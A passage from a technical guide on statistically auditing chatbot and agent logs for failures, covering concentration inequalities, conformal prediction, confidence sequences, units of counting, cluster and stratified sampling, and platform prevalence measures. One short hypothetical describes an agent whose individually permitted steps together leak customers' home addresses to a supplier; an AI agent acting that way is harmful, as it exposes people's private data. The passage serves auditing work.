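The same limit holds for errors in the other direction. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 3,000 and scores from 0 to 1 gives ε ≈ 0.022. If the sampled conversations have an average severity of 0.010, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the average severity across the whole log is below about 0.032.

Hoeffding's inequality is best known for independent draws, but Hoeffding also showed that it holds for sampling without replacement. He proved that for any continuous convex function f, the expected value of f(sum of the sampled scores) is no larger without replacement than with it. The inequality's proof depends only on the expected value of an exponential of the sum, and exponentials are convex, so any limit proved this way for sampling with replacement also holds without it.

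Sampling without replacement is in fact better, because it partly corrects itself. After k − 1 draws, the expected value of the next score is

(Nμ − the sum of the scores so far) / (N − k + 1),

so a run of high scores leaves a log with a lower average. Robert Serfling used this in 1974 to replace n in Hoeffding's exponent with n / (1 − (n − 1)/N). For 3,000 conversations out of 10,000,000 this narrows the margin by about 0.015%, which is too little to matter. If the log contained only 6,000 conversations, the margin would shrink from 0.022 to 0.016. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, slightly improve Serfling's result for samples of more than half the population. In most of their tests on populations of 10,000, the Hoeffding and Serfling limits stayed close until the sample reached half the population, and then Serfling's dropped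 towards zero.

Both inequalities must hold for the worst possible set of scores, so they are a poor choice for yes-or-no labels. A clean sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of 2.2% by Hoeffding's inequality and 0.1% by the exact method. Severity scores usually cluster near zero, and *Bernstein's inequality* gives a smaller margin for such scores because it uses their variance as well as their range. If the standard deviation of the scores in the log were 0.05, the margin would fall from 0.022 to about 0.0026. The auditor doesn't know that standard deviation, but Bardenet and Maillard also prove a version that estimates it from the sample.

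### A log in which one program sent half the traffic

Draws without replacement aren't independent. If 10,000 of the 10,000,000 conversations in a log are failures and the first one drawn is a failure, the chance that the second is a failure falls slightly, from 10,000 in 10,000,000 to 9,999 in 9,999,999. But the draws are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint probabilities, so before any are drawn, the 500th is as likely to be a failure as the first.

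The exact limit does not require the conversations themselves to be independent. It holds even if one user's failure makes another's more likely, or if a program repeats the same request all night.

Suppose a single program sent 5,000,000 of the month's conversations, all so similar that they either all pass or all fail, which is about as dependent as traffic can be. If they all fail, at least half the log consists of failures, and the chance of a clean sample is about 1 in 2^3000. If they all pass, every failure is in the other half of the log, which came from people. Suppose 10,000 of those conversations fail, a rate of 0.2%. The sample will contain about 1,500 conversations from people, and the chance that it is clean is 0.04969. The chance is exactly the same when 10,000 failures are scattered evenly over the whole log, because the formula contains only N, D and n.

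This kind of repetition doesn't undermine the auditor's claim, which is only about the log, where the program's 5,000,000 conversations are half of the total. It ruined the developer's test set of 30 templates because the developer wanted to draw a conclusion about traffic outside that set.

The program does affect how useful the claim is, because people who use the chatbot may not care that a program's requests succeeded. The 1,500 or so sampled conversations that came from people are a simple random sample of all such conversations, so finding no failures among them limits the failure rate for people's conversations to about 0.2%. If the auditor wants to generalise beyond the log, the program's 1,500 sampled conversations are close to a single trial of how the chatbot would handle a different program.

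### Choosing among several filters or models

Suppose an operator wants to use the sample to choose among 20 filters that would block risky replies. For each filter, the auditor counts the failures in the sample that it would have let through. One filter would have let none through, so the operator picks it and claims a limit of 0.1%.

That claim is too strong, because the operator picked the filter for its good result. Suppose every filter lets through failures in 0.1% of the log's conversations. Each then has about a 5% chance of a clean sample, and if the filters miss unrelated sets of conversations, the chance that at least one gets a clean sample is about 64%.

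The remedy relies on the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. If the auditor computes each of the 20 limits at 99.75% confidence, each is wrong with probability at most 0.25%, so all 20 hold with probability at least 95%, including the one for whichever filter the operator chooses. The errors don't need to be independent, so the auditor can use the same 3,000 labels for every filter.

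For a clean sample and K candidates, the limit is roughly ln(K/0.05)/n. It is about 0.1% for one candidate, 0.2% for 20 and 0.33% for 1,000. A filter with an adjustable threshold can have infinitely many settings, but they can divide a log of 10,000,000 scored conversations in at most 10,000,001 ways. Counting each of these as a candidate gives a limit of about 0.64%.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a way to check what programs miss when they select items from a fixed collection, by sampling at random from the items they left out. The method covers a list of programs written down in advance, and these programs must not depend on the labels used to certify them. Developers may still design the programs by trial and error, provided they keep the certification sample separate from the design data.

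Comparing models is harder than comparing filters because the log contains only the deployed model's replies. The auditor can send the opening message of each sampled conversation to every candidate model and label the new replies. The results then apply only to first replies to the month's opening messages, because nobody knows how the users would have responded to the new replies.

With a flexible predictor, there may be too many candidates for a simple union bound. Learning theorists study a similar problem under the name *transduction*. In *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (2014), the population is a fixed set of points, with no assumption about where they came from, and the points to label are chosen at random. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2011) bounds the gap between a predictor's errors on the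 labelled points and on the rest, for all the candidate predictors at once.

### Conformal prediction under a sampling design

An auditor can also use an automatic grader to predict the severity of individual conversations that nobody has read, but the predictions come without a guarantee. *Conformal prediction* turns them into intervals that contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

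Suppose the grader was trained before the draw and isn't changed afterwards. Reviewers score the 3,000 sampled conversations, and the auditor calculates how far the grader's prediction was from each score. The auditor sorts these 3,000 errors from smallest to largest and labels the 2,851st q (2,851 is 95% of 3,001, rounded up). The interval for an unread conversation is the grader's prediction plus or minus q.

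This works because one more conversation drawn at random from the rest of the log would be exchangeable with the 3,000 already sampled. Its error is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 3,001 errors, from smallest to largest. It is among the 2,851 smallest with probability 2,851/3,001, just over 95%, and in that case it can't exceed q. Ties can only raise the probability that it doesn't exceed q. The argument holds regardless of the grader's quality, though a bad grader produces wide intervals.

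Conformal methods usually assume exchangeability. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, assumes that the cases used to set the threshold, those used to audit it and those met in deployment are all exchangeable. But as Wieczorek (2024) points out in *Design-based conformal prediction*, simple random sampling from a finite population is enough to guarantee exchangeability. The extra conversation is only a way of describing an average over the log. Across all possible samples, an average of at least 95% of the unread conversations have scores inside their intervals. To cover next month's conversations, the auditor would have to assume exchangeability.

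Wieczorek extends the method to some other sampling designs. If the auditor samples with unequal chances and with replacement, they weight each error by one divided by its conversation's chance of selection and take q from the weighted ranking. The unread conversation gets the weight it would have had in the sample, so the auditor has to know its chance of selection too. The proof doesn't cover unequal-probability sampling without replacement, but Wieczorek expects the method to be a good approximation there when the sample is a small part of the population, and simulations support this.

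A 95% hit rate can still be worthless for finding failures. Suppose 99% of the conversations have a severity of zero, and the grader predicts zero for every conversation. At least 2,851 of the 3,000 errors will almost certainly be zero, so q is zero and every interval contains only zero. These intervals cover 99% of the log but miss every failure. Wieczorek cites the same concern about rare but important groups. No conformal method can guarantee the hit rate separately for every possible kind of case.

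The 95% is also an average over draws, so a particular set of 3,000 labels may yield a somewhat lower rate. To address this, Zwart uses a more cautious threshold, which lets a user ask for, say, a hit rate of at least 90% with at least 90% confidence. Zwart also observes that the hit rate doesn't determine how often a system acts on its prediction or how often it is wrong when it does. Measuring those rates takes a second labelled sample that wasn't used to set the threshold.

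### Stopping early

Labelling is slow, so an auditor would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. But the exact limit assumes a sample size chosen in advance, so stopping when the numbers look good raises the risk of error.

An auditor can certify a failure rate below 1% with a sample of 299 conversations with no failures, or 473 with at most one. A log whose true failure rate is 1% passes each test slightly less than 5% of the time. If the auditor checks the results after 299 labels and continues to 473 when there has been a failure, the log has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time. Further checks would raise this figure.

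A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one calculated after each label, such that with probability at least 95% all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the results after every label, stop at any point for any reason, and report the current interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct such sequences for a fixed population in which only the order of the draws is random.

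For yes-or-no labels, the auditor first gives every possible value of D a positive weight, choosing any weights that sum to 1. After each label, the auditor updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A value of D rises above its starting weight if the labels seen so far are more probable under that value than under the other values on average. The auditor keeps every value of D whose starting weight is less than 20 times its current weight.

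The starting weights look like a prior opinion about D, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone to believe them. For the true D, the ratio of starting weight to current weight equals

(the weighted average, over all values of D, of the probability of the labels so far) / (their probability under the true D).

This ratio is 1 before any labels. Each new label may raise or lower it, but its expected value doesn't rise, as with a gambler's fortune in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. By *Ville's inequality*, such a fortune has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if it starts at 1 and never becomes negative. The auditor therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true D, however many times they look.

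Early stopping saves the most work when a system's failure rate is far from the claimed limit. If an operator claims a failure rate of at most 1% and reviewers find 8 failures in the first 160 conversations, an auditor who started from equal weights can rule out every rate of 1% or less and stop, leaving 2,840 conversations unread. In a simulated opinion poll of 1,000 people, 650 of whom favoured one candidate, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas could identify the majority candidate after 123 calls.

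This method gives a wider interval than a fixed-size sample with the same number of labels. After 3,000 clean labels, equal starting weights on all failure rates give an upper limit of about 0.37%, compared with 0.1% for a fixed-size sample. An auditor who expects few failures can put more of the starting weight on low rates. If the weights are highest at zero, fall off smoothly, and give an average failure rate of 0.1%, the limit after 3,000 clean labels is about 0.15%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 4,700. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that badly chosen weights widen the intervals but leave the guarantee intact, as long as the auditor sets them without looking at the data. For a system that is probably very good, a fixed sample of 3,000 still reaches 0.1% with fewer labels.

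Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive confidence sequences for severity scores, based on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives a general way to adapt sequences to sampling without replacement. To test whether the log's average is m, one calculates at each step what the remaining conversations would have to average if m were correct, and tests the next score against that. The paper mentions vote auditing as an application, where a tight sequence can lead to a faster decision.

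Reviewers must label the conversations in the random order of the draw. If they label the short ones first and stop when the result looks good, the sample consists of short conversations, and the guarantee no longer applies. They also can't skip a difficult conversation and come back to it later, because every conversation up to the stopping point needs a label.

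## What counts as one case: messages, conversations, users and views

The certificate for the closed log puts an upper bound on the share of conversations that fail. It doesn't show how many users got a bad answer or how many replies were wrong. A system's failure rate depends on which unit the auditor counts, and switching from one reasonable unit to another can reverse which of two systems has the lower rate.

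### Four failure rates from one small log

Suppose chatbots A and B have each answered 100 messages from 10 users, in 20 conversations of five messages. Users can publish an answer on a web page, so some answers have many readers. Each chatbot's answers have had 1,000 views in total.

Chatbot A got all ten of its answers wrong in two conversations with different users. Each answer had one view, from the user who received it. Chatbot B gave four wrong answers, one in each of four conversations with the same user. That user published one of the answers, which had 197 views, while the other three had one view each. A conversation counts as a failure if it includes at least one wrong answer, and a user counts as a failure if they received at least one.

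| Unit | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 10 of 100 (10%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Conversation | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| User | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| View | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

B is better per message and per user, and A is better per conversation and per view. The per-conversation result also depends on the rule for combining messages. If a conversation counted as failed only when most of its answers were wrong, A would still have two failed conversations and B would have none.

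Real figures also depend on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. If both figures cover the same week, affected users average one-seventh as many messages with these signs as all active users average in total. If active users average 35 messages a week, affected users would average five with these signs.

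The right unit depends on the harm. A company that pays staff to correct wrong answers will want a rate per message, while a health regulator may ask how many people received dangerous dosage advice. A rate per user is usually higher over a month than over a week, because a user who sees no failure one week may see one the next.

A certificate for one unit doesn't apply to another. Suppose the 10,000,000 conversations in the log average 10 messages each, for a total of 100,000,000 messages. Even if a certificate establishes that fewer than 10,000 conversations failed, those could be the longest ones. If each had 1,000 messages and all of them were wrong, nearly 10% of all messages would be failures. The auditor can calculate this worst case from the conversation lengths in the log.

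Failures may well concentrate in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Suppose 5% of the log's conversations have 100 messages each and together contain half of all the messages. A random sample of messages would then take about half its cases from these long conversations, compared with only about 5% for a random sample of conversations.

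### Why 3,000 messages can be worth 450

An auditor could estimate the failure rate per message by drawing 3,000 messages separately from the whole log. It may be more convenient to draw 150 conversations of 20 messages each and label every message, which statisticians call *cluster sampling*. This gives less information for the same number of labels, because a chatbot's misunderstanding of a user in one message often continues into the next.

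To calculate the loss, suppose every conversation has m messages. Draw one conversation at random, put its messages in random order, and let y_1 to y_m be their labels, with 1 for a failure. Each label has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate per message, and any two labels have the same correlation r. Both quantities describe the closed log, since only the draw is random. The variance of the number of failures in the conversation is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

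Var(y_1 + … + y_m) = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

Now draw k conversations, which contain n = km messages. In a large log the draws are practically independent, so their variances add up. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by n, and its variance is

k × mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The mean of a simple random sample of n messages would have variance σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

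With 20 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 3,000 messages give as much information as about 450 independent ones. At a failure rate of 1%, this raises the standard error from 0.18 to 0.47 percentage points. The equivalent number of independent messages would be 3,000 if the correlation were zero, and 150 if all messages in a conversation always passed or failed together. Kaur's figure for related prompts from the same template agrees with this formula.

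The loss comes from drawing messages in groups. It doesn't occur when the auditor draws messages individually from the whole log, or when the auditor draws conversations with equal chances and estimates a rate per conversation.

An auditor can also take only a few messages from each conversation, in which case m is the number taken. Three messages from each of 1,000 conversations have a design effect of 1.6, so the 3,000 messages give the same precision as 1,875 sampled independently. The formula is approximate because real conversations differ in length. In practice the auditor doesn't need to know r, because they can estimate the variance from how the numbers of failures and messages vary between the sampled conversations.

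If the reviewers find no failures, they cannot estimate r from the sample, because the labels don't vary. Treating 3,000 clean messages as 450 independent ones would give an upper limit of about 0.67%, but this depends on a guess about r. The exact method treats the conversation as the unit. If 150 randomly drawn conversations contain no failures, the upper limit is about 2% of conversations. The same limit applies to messages, because every reply in a failed conversation could be wrong. It is twenty times the limit from 3,000 clean messages drawn separately.

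Cluster sampling can still be more efficient if reviewers need context. OpenAI observes that signs of risk may be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A reviewer who judges one random message in a 20-message conversation, and first reads everything before it, reads 10.5 messages on average. Judging 3,000 separate messages this way would therefore mean reading 31,500. The same amount of reading would cover 1,575 whole conversations. At a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, judging every message in them would provide as much information as judging about 4,700 separately sampled messages. Above a correlation of 0.5, sampling separate messages is more efficient.

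### Failures spread over an agent's run

An AI agent carries out a long task in steps, calling tools such as a file reader or an email program. Suppose an agent opens a customer file, copies a table into a new document and emails the document to a supplier. A reviewer who saw each step on its own would pass it, because the agent is allowed to read files, create documents and write to suppliers. But together the steps have disclosed customers' home addresses to the supplier. Even if every run ended this way, a sample of isolated steps would give a failure rate of zero, however many steps it included, so the auditor has to sample whole runs.

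Some logs don't show which actions belong together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied agents through its public API, the interface that customers' programs use to reach the model. It analysed individual tool calls instead of trying to infer how each customer had built its agent, so it could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. It can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but that covers only one product.

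A failure rate per run also depends on how long the runs are. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, about 1% of runs with 100 steps will contain a failure, and 9.5% of runs with 1,000 steps. Two equally reliable agents would get very different rates if one took on longer tasks. An auditor who compares them should use similar tasks or report the length of the runs. It may be unclear where a run ends, for example when an agent saves notes for the next day or passes part of its work to another agent. The auditor has to decide this before drawing the sample, since dividing one failed run into ten parts could turn it into one failure and nine successes.

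### How Meta and YouTube count views

Social platforms faced the choice of unit before AI companies did, because a prohibited post may have a million readers or none. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a measure called *prevalence*, the estimated percentage of content views that went to content its rules prohibit. If item j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 when the item breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, then

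prevalence = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same formula at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Weighting each item by its number of views is called *exposure weighting*. Sampling views at random applies this weighting automatically because, as Facebook (2019) explains, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once. The company compares sampling views to testing the air for the concentration of a pollutant.

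Meta records a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and another when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Reviewers label the content shown in a sample of views, checking the entire post even if the user saw only part of it. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects more violations. It publishes a 95% range for the share of views that showed violating content, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare for a precise estimate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a range of 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

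These figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. The measure also assumes that harm is proportional to views, so five people who each see a post once count the same as one person who sees it five times. For fake accounts, Meta counts accounts instead of views because it assumes that a fake account does harm even if nobody looks at it. It estimated that 5% of monthly active accounts were fake at the end of 2021.

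The unit used to count removed content can be arbitrary. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), a removed post with four photos counts as five pieces of content on Facebook, one for each photo and one for the post, but as one piece on Instagram.

YouTube's *violative view rate* is the estimated share of video views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* defends counting views by comparing a bad video that stayed up for over a day but had 100 views with one that reached thousands of people within hours. A measure of how quickly YouTube removes videos would rate the second case as better, although more people saw the video.

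*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples views. A classifier scores each video for its risk of breaking the rules. YouTube uses the scores to divide views into four strata, with a fifth for unscored videos, and draws thousands of views a day at random from the strata. Human reviewers label the sampled videos. The quarterly violative view rate is the average of the daily estimates, weighted by each day's views. From the start of 2020 to early 2021, the rate was between 0.17% and 0.20%, with a margin of error of at most 0.015 percentage points.

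### Why a sample of views can't easily count posts

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance, to assess its published figures. The panel asked Facebook to report the prevalence of prohibited material as a share of posts as well as of views. The share of posts would measure how much of this material people post, while the existing share of views measures how much they see.

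In principle, an auditor can convert a sample of views into a sample of posts by weighting each sampled post by 1/C_j, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Plumb's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains why Facebook and the panel expected poor results. A few posts get most of the views, so the sample would contain few rarely viewed posts, and each of those would carry a very large weight, as in Basu's elephant example. Posts with no views could not appear in the sample. Facebook would also have to sample continuously, or it would miss posts that it had already removed. Plumb concluded that a rate per post would need a separate sampling and labelling effort.

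An AI auditor would have trouble using a sample of messages to estimate the share of users who encountered a failure. Weighting can correct for heavy users appearing more often, but one message doesn't show whether the same user encountered a failure in another message. The auditor has to sample users and examine all their messages, or at least a known random share of them.

### What the outside assessors examined

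Plumb (2019), then Facebook's head of product policy research, wrote in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the advisory group found Facebook's measures reasonable and in line with best practice. The group received confidential descriptions of the methods and could question the engineers, but it had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2019) disclosed that Facebook's advisers were paid.

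Google commissioned and funded Barnett's review of YouTube's method, and Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He tested whether five strata were too few, using an invented population with a true rate of 0.2% and a sample of 4,000 views a day. Going from five strata to nine reduced the standard deviation of the daily estimate only from 0.054 to 0.052 percentage points. Averaging 91 independent daily estimates, each with a standard deviation of 0.054 points, would give a quarterly margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported for its most recent quarters.

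Barnett worked from documents and interviews, without access to YouTube's data or code, and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' labels. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which matches the margin of error, but his table has 0.17% to 0.20%.

In 2022, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's internal controls and how Meta calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021. It judged Meta's statements about both fair "in all material respects", but expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly.

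The three reviews therefore support the sampling method, and in Meta's case the calculation, but none included an independent check of the labels. Changes in labelling can shift an estimate by more than the width of its published range. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

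## Sampling risky traffic more heavily without biasing the estimate

For some kinds of violation, Meta labels a larger share of the views it expects to contain violations. A chatbot's auditor can do the same with conversations. Suppose a classifier has flagged 1% of the log, or 100,000 conversations, and 10% of these are failures, compared with 0.01% of the other 9,900,000. The log then contains 10,990 failures, a rate of about 0.11%.

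A simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 30 flagged ones and about three failures. The estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.061 percentage points, more than half the rate. If the auditor instead draws 698 flagged conversations and 2,302 others, the standard error falls to 0.024 points. Matching that precision with a simple random sample would take about 19,800 labeled conversations, 6.6 times as many.

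The auditor has to give each flagged conversation less weight when estimating the failure rate, because the sample contains a much larger share of them than the traffic does. About 70 of the 3,000 labels would be failures, so the unweighted estimate would be 2.3%, which is too high.

### Strata and Neyman allocation

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the log into strata and draws a simple random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the N conversations, and p̂_h is the failure rate among the n_h conversations sampled from it, the estimate for the whole log is

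p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h, where W_h = N_h / N.

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator again, with an inclusion probability of n_h/N_h for every conversation in stratum h. In the example, each flagged failure counts for about 143 conversations and each unflagged failure for about 4,300. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the classifier is, as long as the auditor fixes the strata before drawing the sample and samples from all of them.

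The classifier's quality affects the variance. When each sample is a small part of its stratum,

Var(p̂) ≈ Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h, where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h)

and p_h is the true failure rate in stratum h. One more label in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor gains by moving a label there. The best allocation makes the reductions equal, which requires

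n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k.

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. In the example, W_h S_h is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0030 for the flagged stratum and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the unflagged stratum, so the flagged conversations get 23% of the labels. The table compares this allocation with other ways to use 3,000 labels.

| Allocation | Flagged | Others | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
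| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 2,970 | 0.061 |
| Proportional to stratum size | 30 | 2,970 | 0.058 |
| Neyman | 698 | 2,302 | 0.024 |
| Equal | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.027 |
| Nearly all flagged | 2,900 | 100 | 0.099 |

Proportional allocation only removes the variation in how many flagged conversations each sample contains, which accounts for 9% of the variance here. Neyman allocation helps much more, but it depends on the failure rates the auditor is trying to estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes it as generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating each stratum's variance would itself take many labels. A rough guess can be enough, though. In the example, an equal split has a standard error only 13% above the minimum. The serious mistake is to sample too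 few unflagged conversations, because a single failure found among them can then multiply the estimate.

The smaller standard error doesn't give the auditor a lower guaranteed limit. In 79% of draws, the 2,302 unflagged conversations will contain no failures. The usual variance formula then treats that stratum as if it were known to have no failures, and gives a standard error of 0.011 points, half the true value. A safer method is to calculate an exact upper limit for each stratum at 97.5% confidence and add the limits, weighted by W_h. With 70 failures among the flagged conversations and none among the others, the total is about 0.28%. A simple random sample with three failures would have given 0.26%. More than half of the stratified limit is an allowance for failures that the classifier may have missed.

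### Stratified evaluation of an image classifier

Fogliato and colleagues measured the benefit of stratification on image-recognition datasets. They had the correct answer for every image, so they could calculate how far each method's estimates would fall from the classifier's true accuracy. Grouping the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that the classifier was correct generally worked better than grouping them by their visual features.

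On every dataset, stratified sampling with proportional allocation gave estimates at least as precise as those from simple random sampling. Stratified sampling needed a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, and about a fifth as many on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs. It saved no labels on Dmlab Frames, because the predictions barely differed between right and wrong answers.

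Neyman allocation was riskier because Fogliato and colleagues had to calculate the variances from the predictions, and in some cases it did worse than simple random sampling. On the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset, it assigned too few labels to images with predictions near 100%, although the classifier's results on them varied a lot. When the team used a larger model's predictions, adjusted to match observed accuracy, Neyman allocation never did worse than simple random sampling. But the adjustment used labels from half of each dataset, a far larger share than an auditor could label in a log of 10,000,000 conversations. Labels from earlier months might work instead if the classifier and the traffic have not changed much.

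They recommend proportional allocation as the default. This makes sense when failures are common and the predictions are good, but in the chatbot example it reduces the standard error by only 5%. An auditor looking for rare failures has to oversample the flagged conversations while still labeling enough of the rest.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

A classifier that gives every conversation a risk score allows finer distinctions than two strata. Suppose the auditor makes n draws with replacement and selects conversation i with probability q_i each time. The *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator* of the failure rate is

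p̂ = (1/n) Σ y_i / (N q_i), summed over the draws.

It is unbiased if every failure has a positive chance of selection. Its variance is

(1/n) × [Σ y_i² / (N² q_i) − p²], with the sum over the whole log.

Making q_i proportional to the predicted chance of failure, r_i, gives no improvement over simple random sampling, even when the predictions are right on average. With q_i = r_i/(Np), each conversation contributes p/N to the sum, since y_i² averages r_i. The total is p, so the variance is p(1 − p)/n, the same as for equal chances. In the example, this design would select about 2,730 flagged conversations and 270 others. It would find more than 270 failures, but each unflagged failure would count for about 36,600 conversations.

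Making q_i proportional to the square root of r_i is best. The auditor then draws about 726 flagged conversations, and the standard error is 0.024 points, almost the same as under Neyman allocation.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a similar rule for the difference estimator, which adds up a model's predictions and uses the sampled labels to correct them. The chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error. If estimates of that error are poor, the result can be less precise than if everyone had the same chance of selection. This happened in an example with Pew survey data, where a model trained on a small dataset was used to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. Sampling more people where the model was uncertain made the estimate less precise because the model was sometimes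 confident and wrong about people who had a tiny chance of selection.

Their remedy is to mix the two designs. If π_i is the score-based inclusion probability and n/N the uniform one, a simple mixture is

(1 − ρ)π_i + ρn/N.

They choose ρ between 0 and 1 to minimise the estimated variance, allowing for some error in the estimates used to calculate it. In the Pew experiment, the mixture beat both original designs. They prove that the mixture is at least as precise as either design when the sample is large and the best ρ is estimated well.

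Even a fixed mixture of uniform and risk-weighted draws limits how much any one conversation can distort the estimate. If an auditor makes a fifth of the draws uniformly, no conversation can count for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, also bounds the weights by adding draws from the original distribution. Without such a bound, estimates can err in either direction. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares weighted estimates with direct counts and finds that, where the sampling distribution covered the failures poorly, some estimates were far too low and others were far too high because a single rare failure had dominated them.

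An auditor can also divide the log into strata, fix the number of labels for each, and sample by score within them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this combined method on six classification datasets. With 50 labels from a breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly less efficient than simple random sampling, but the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. With 80 labels from a handwritten-digit dataset, sampling by score alone was 3.44 times as efficient as simple random sampling, and the combined method was 2.20 times as efficient.

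### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest samples by score every day to estimate the share of views that went to prohibited content. Dobi and colleagues describe the system, which gives each item j a weight of

w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is the number of views the item received that day and s_j is a risk score from the company's safety models. In production, ν and γ are both 1, so the weight is roughly views times score. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median. The small constant ε is a floor that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. It keeps the estimate from systematically missing them, but it doesn't prevent extreme weights. With the value of one in a million used in Pinterest's simulation, a sampled item with a score near zero could count for up to a million times as much as one with a score of 1.

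To select m items, the system uses *weighted reservoir sampling*. As each item arrives, the system draws a random number U_j between 0 and 1 and computes

κ_j = −ln(U_j) / w_j.

The method keeps the m items with the smallest values of κ_j, so it can sample tens of millions of items in one pass while holding only m of them in memory. κ_j acts like a random waiting time that is half as long on average for an item with twice the weight. The chance that item j comes first is therefore p_j = w_j / Σ w_k, and the same rule, applied to the remaining items, gives their chances of coming second. When the sample is a small part of the population, item j's inclusion probability is about m × p_j.

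A language model then labels the sampled items, which introduces errors that the random draw does not control. The estimated share of views is the *Hansen-Hurwitz ratio*

θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j), summed over the sample,

where Y_j is 1 for a prohibited item and 0 otherwise. With the production settings, the view counts cancel and each item counts in proportion to 1/(s_j + ε). Suppose a sample contains four items with a score of 0.8, two of them prohibited, and six permitted items with a score of 0.1. The high-scoring items have a weight of 1.25 each and the others a weight of 10, so the estimate is 2.5/65, or 3.8%, although 20% of the sampled items are prohibited. The formula strictly applies to draws with replacement, but Dobi and colleagues report similar estimates from both kinds of draw when the population is large. A ratio of two estimates has a small bias, which disappears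 as the sample grows.

For the 95% interval, the system calculates e_j = C_j(Y_j − θ̂)/p_j for each sampled item. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values, divided by √m and by the average of C_j/p_j. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of θ̂. Like the usual approximation for a simple random sample, this formula doesn't work when the sample contains no prohibited items. The system also recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the day's draws and flags days when a few heavily weighted items determine the result.

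The system records how each sampled item's views were divided between countries and parts of the site, so analysts can use the same sample to estimate a rate for each country or part of the site. Each of these estimates uses fewer relevant items, so its interval is wider.

### How much Pinterest gained

In a year of production at Pinterest, sampling by views and score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many prohibited items per label in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, and these ratios don't show how much the intervals narrowed. Prohibited items with high scores get less weight in the estimate, so finding ten times as many does not make it ten times as efficient.

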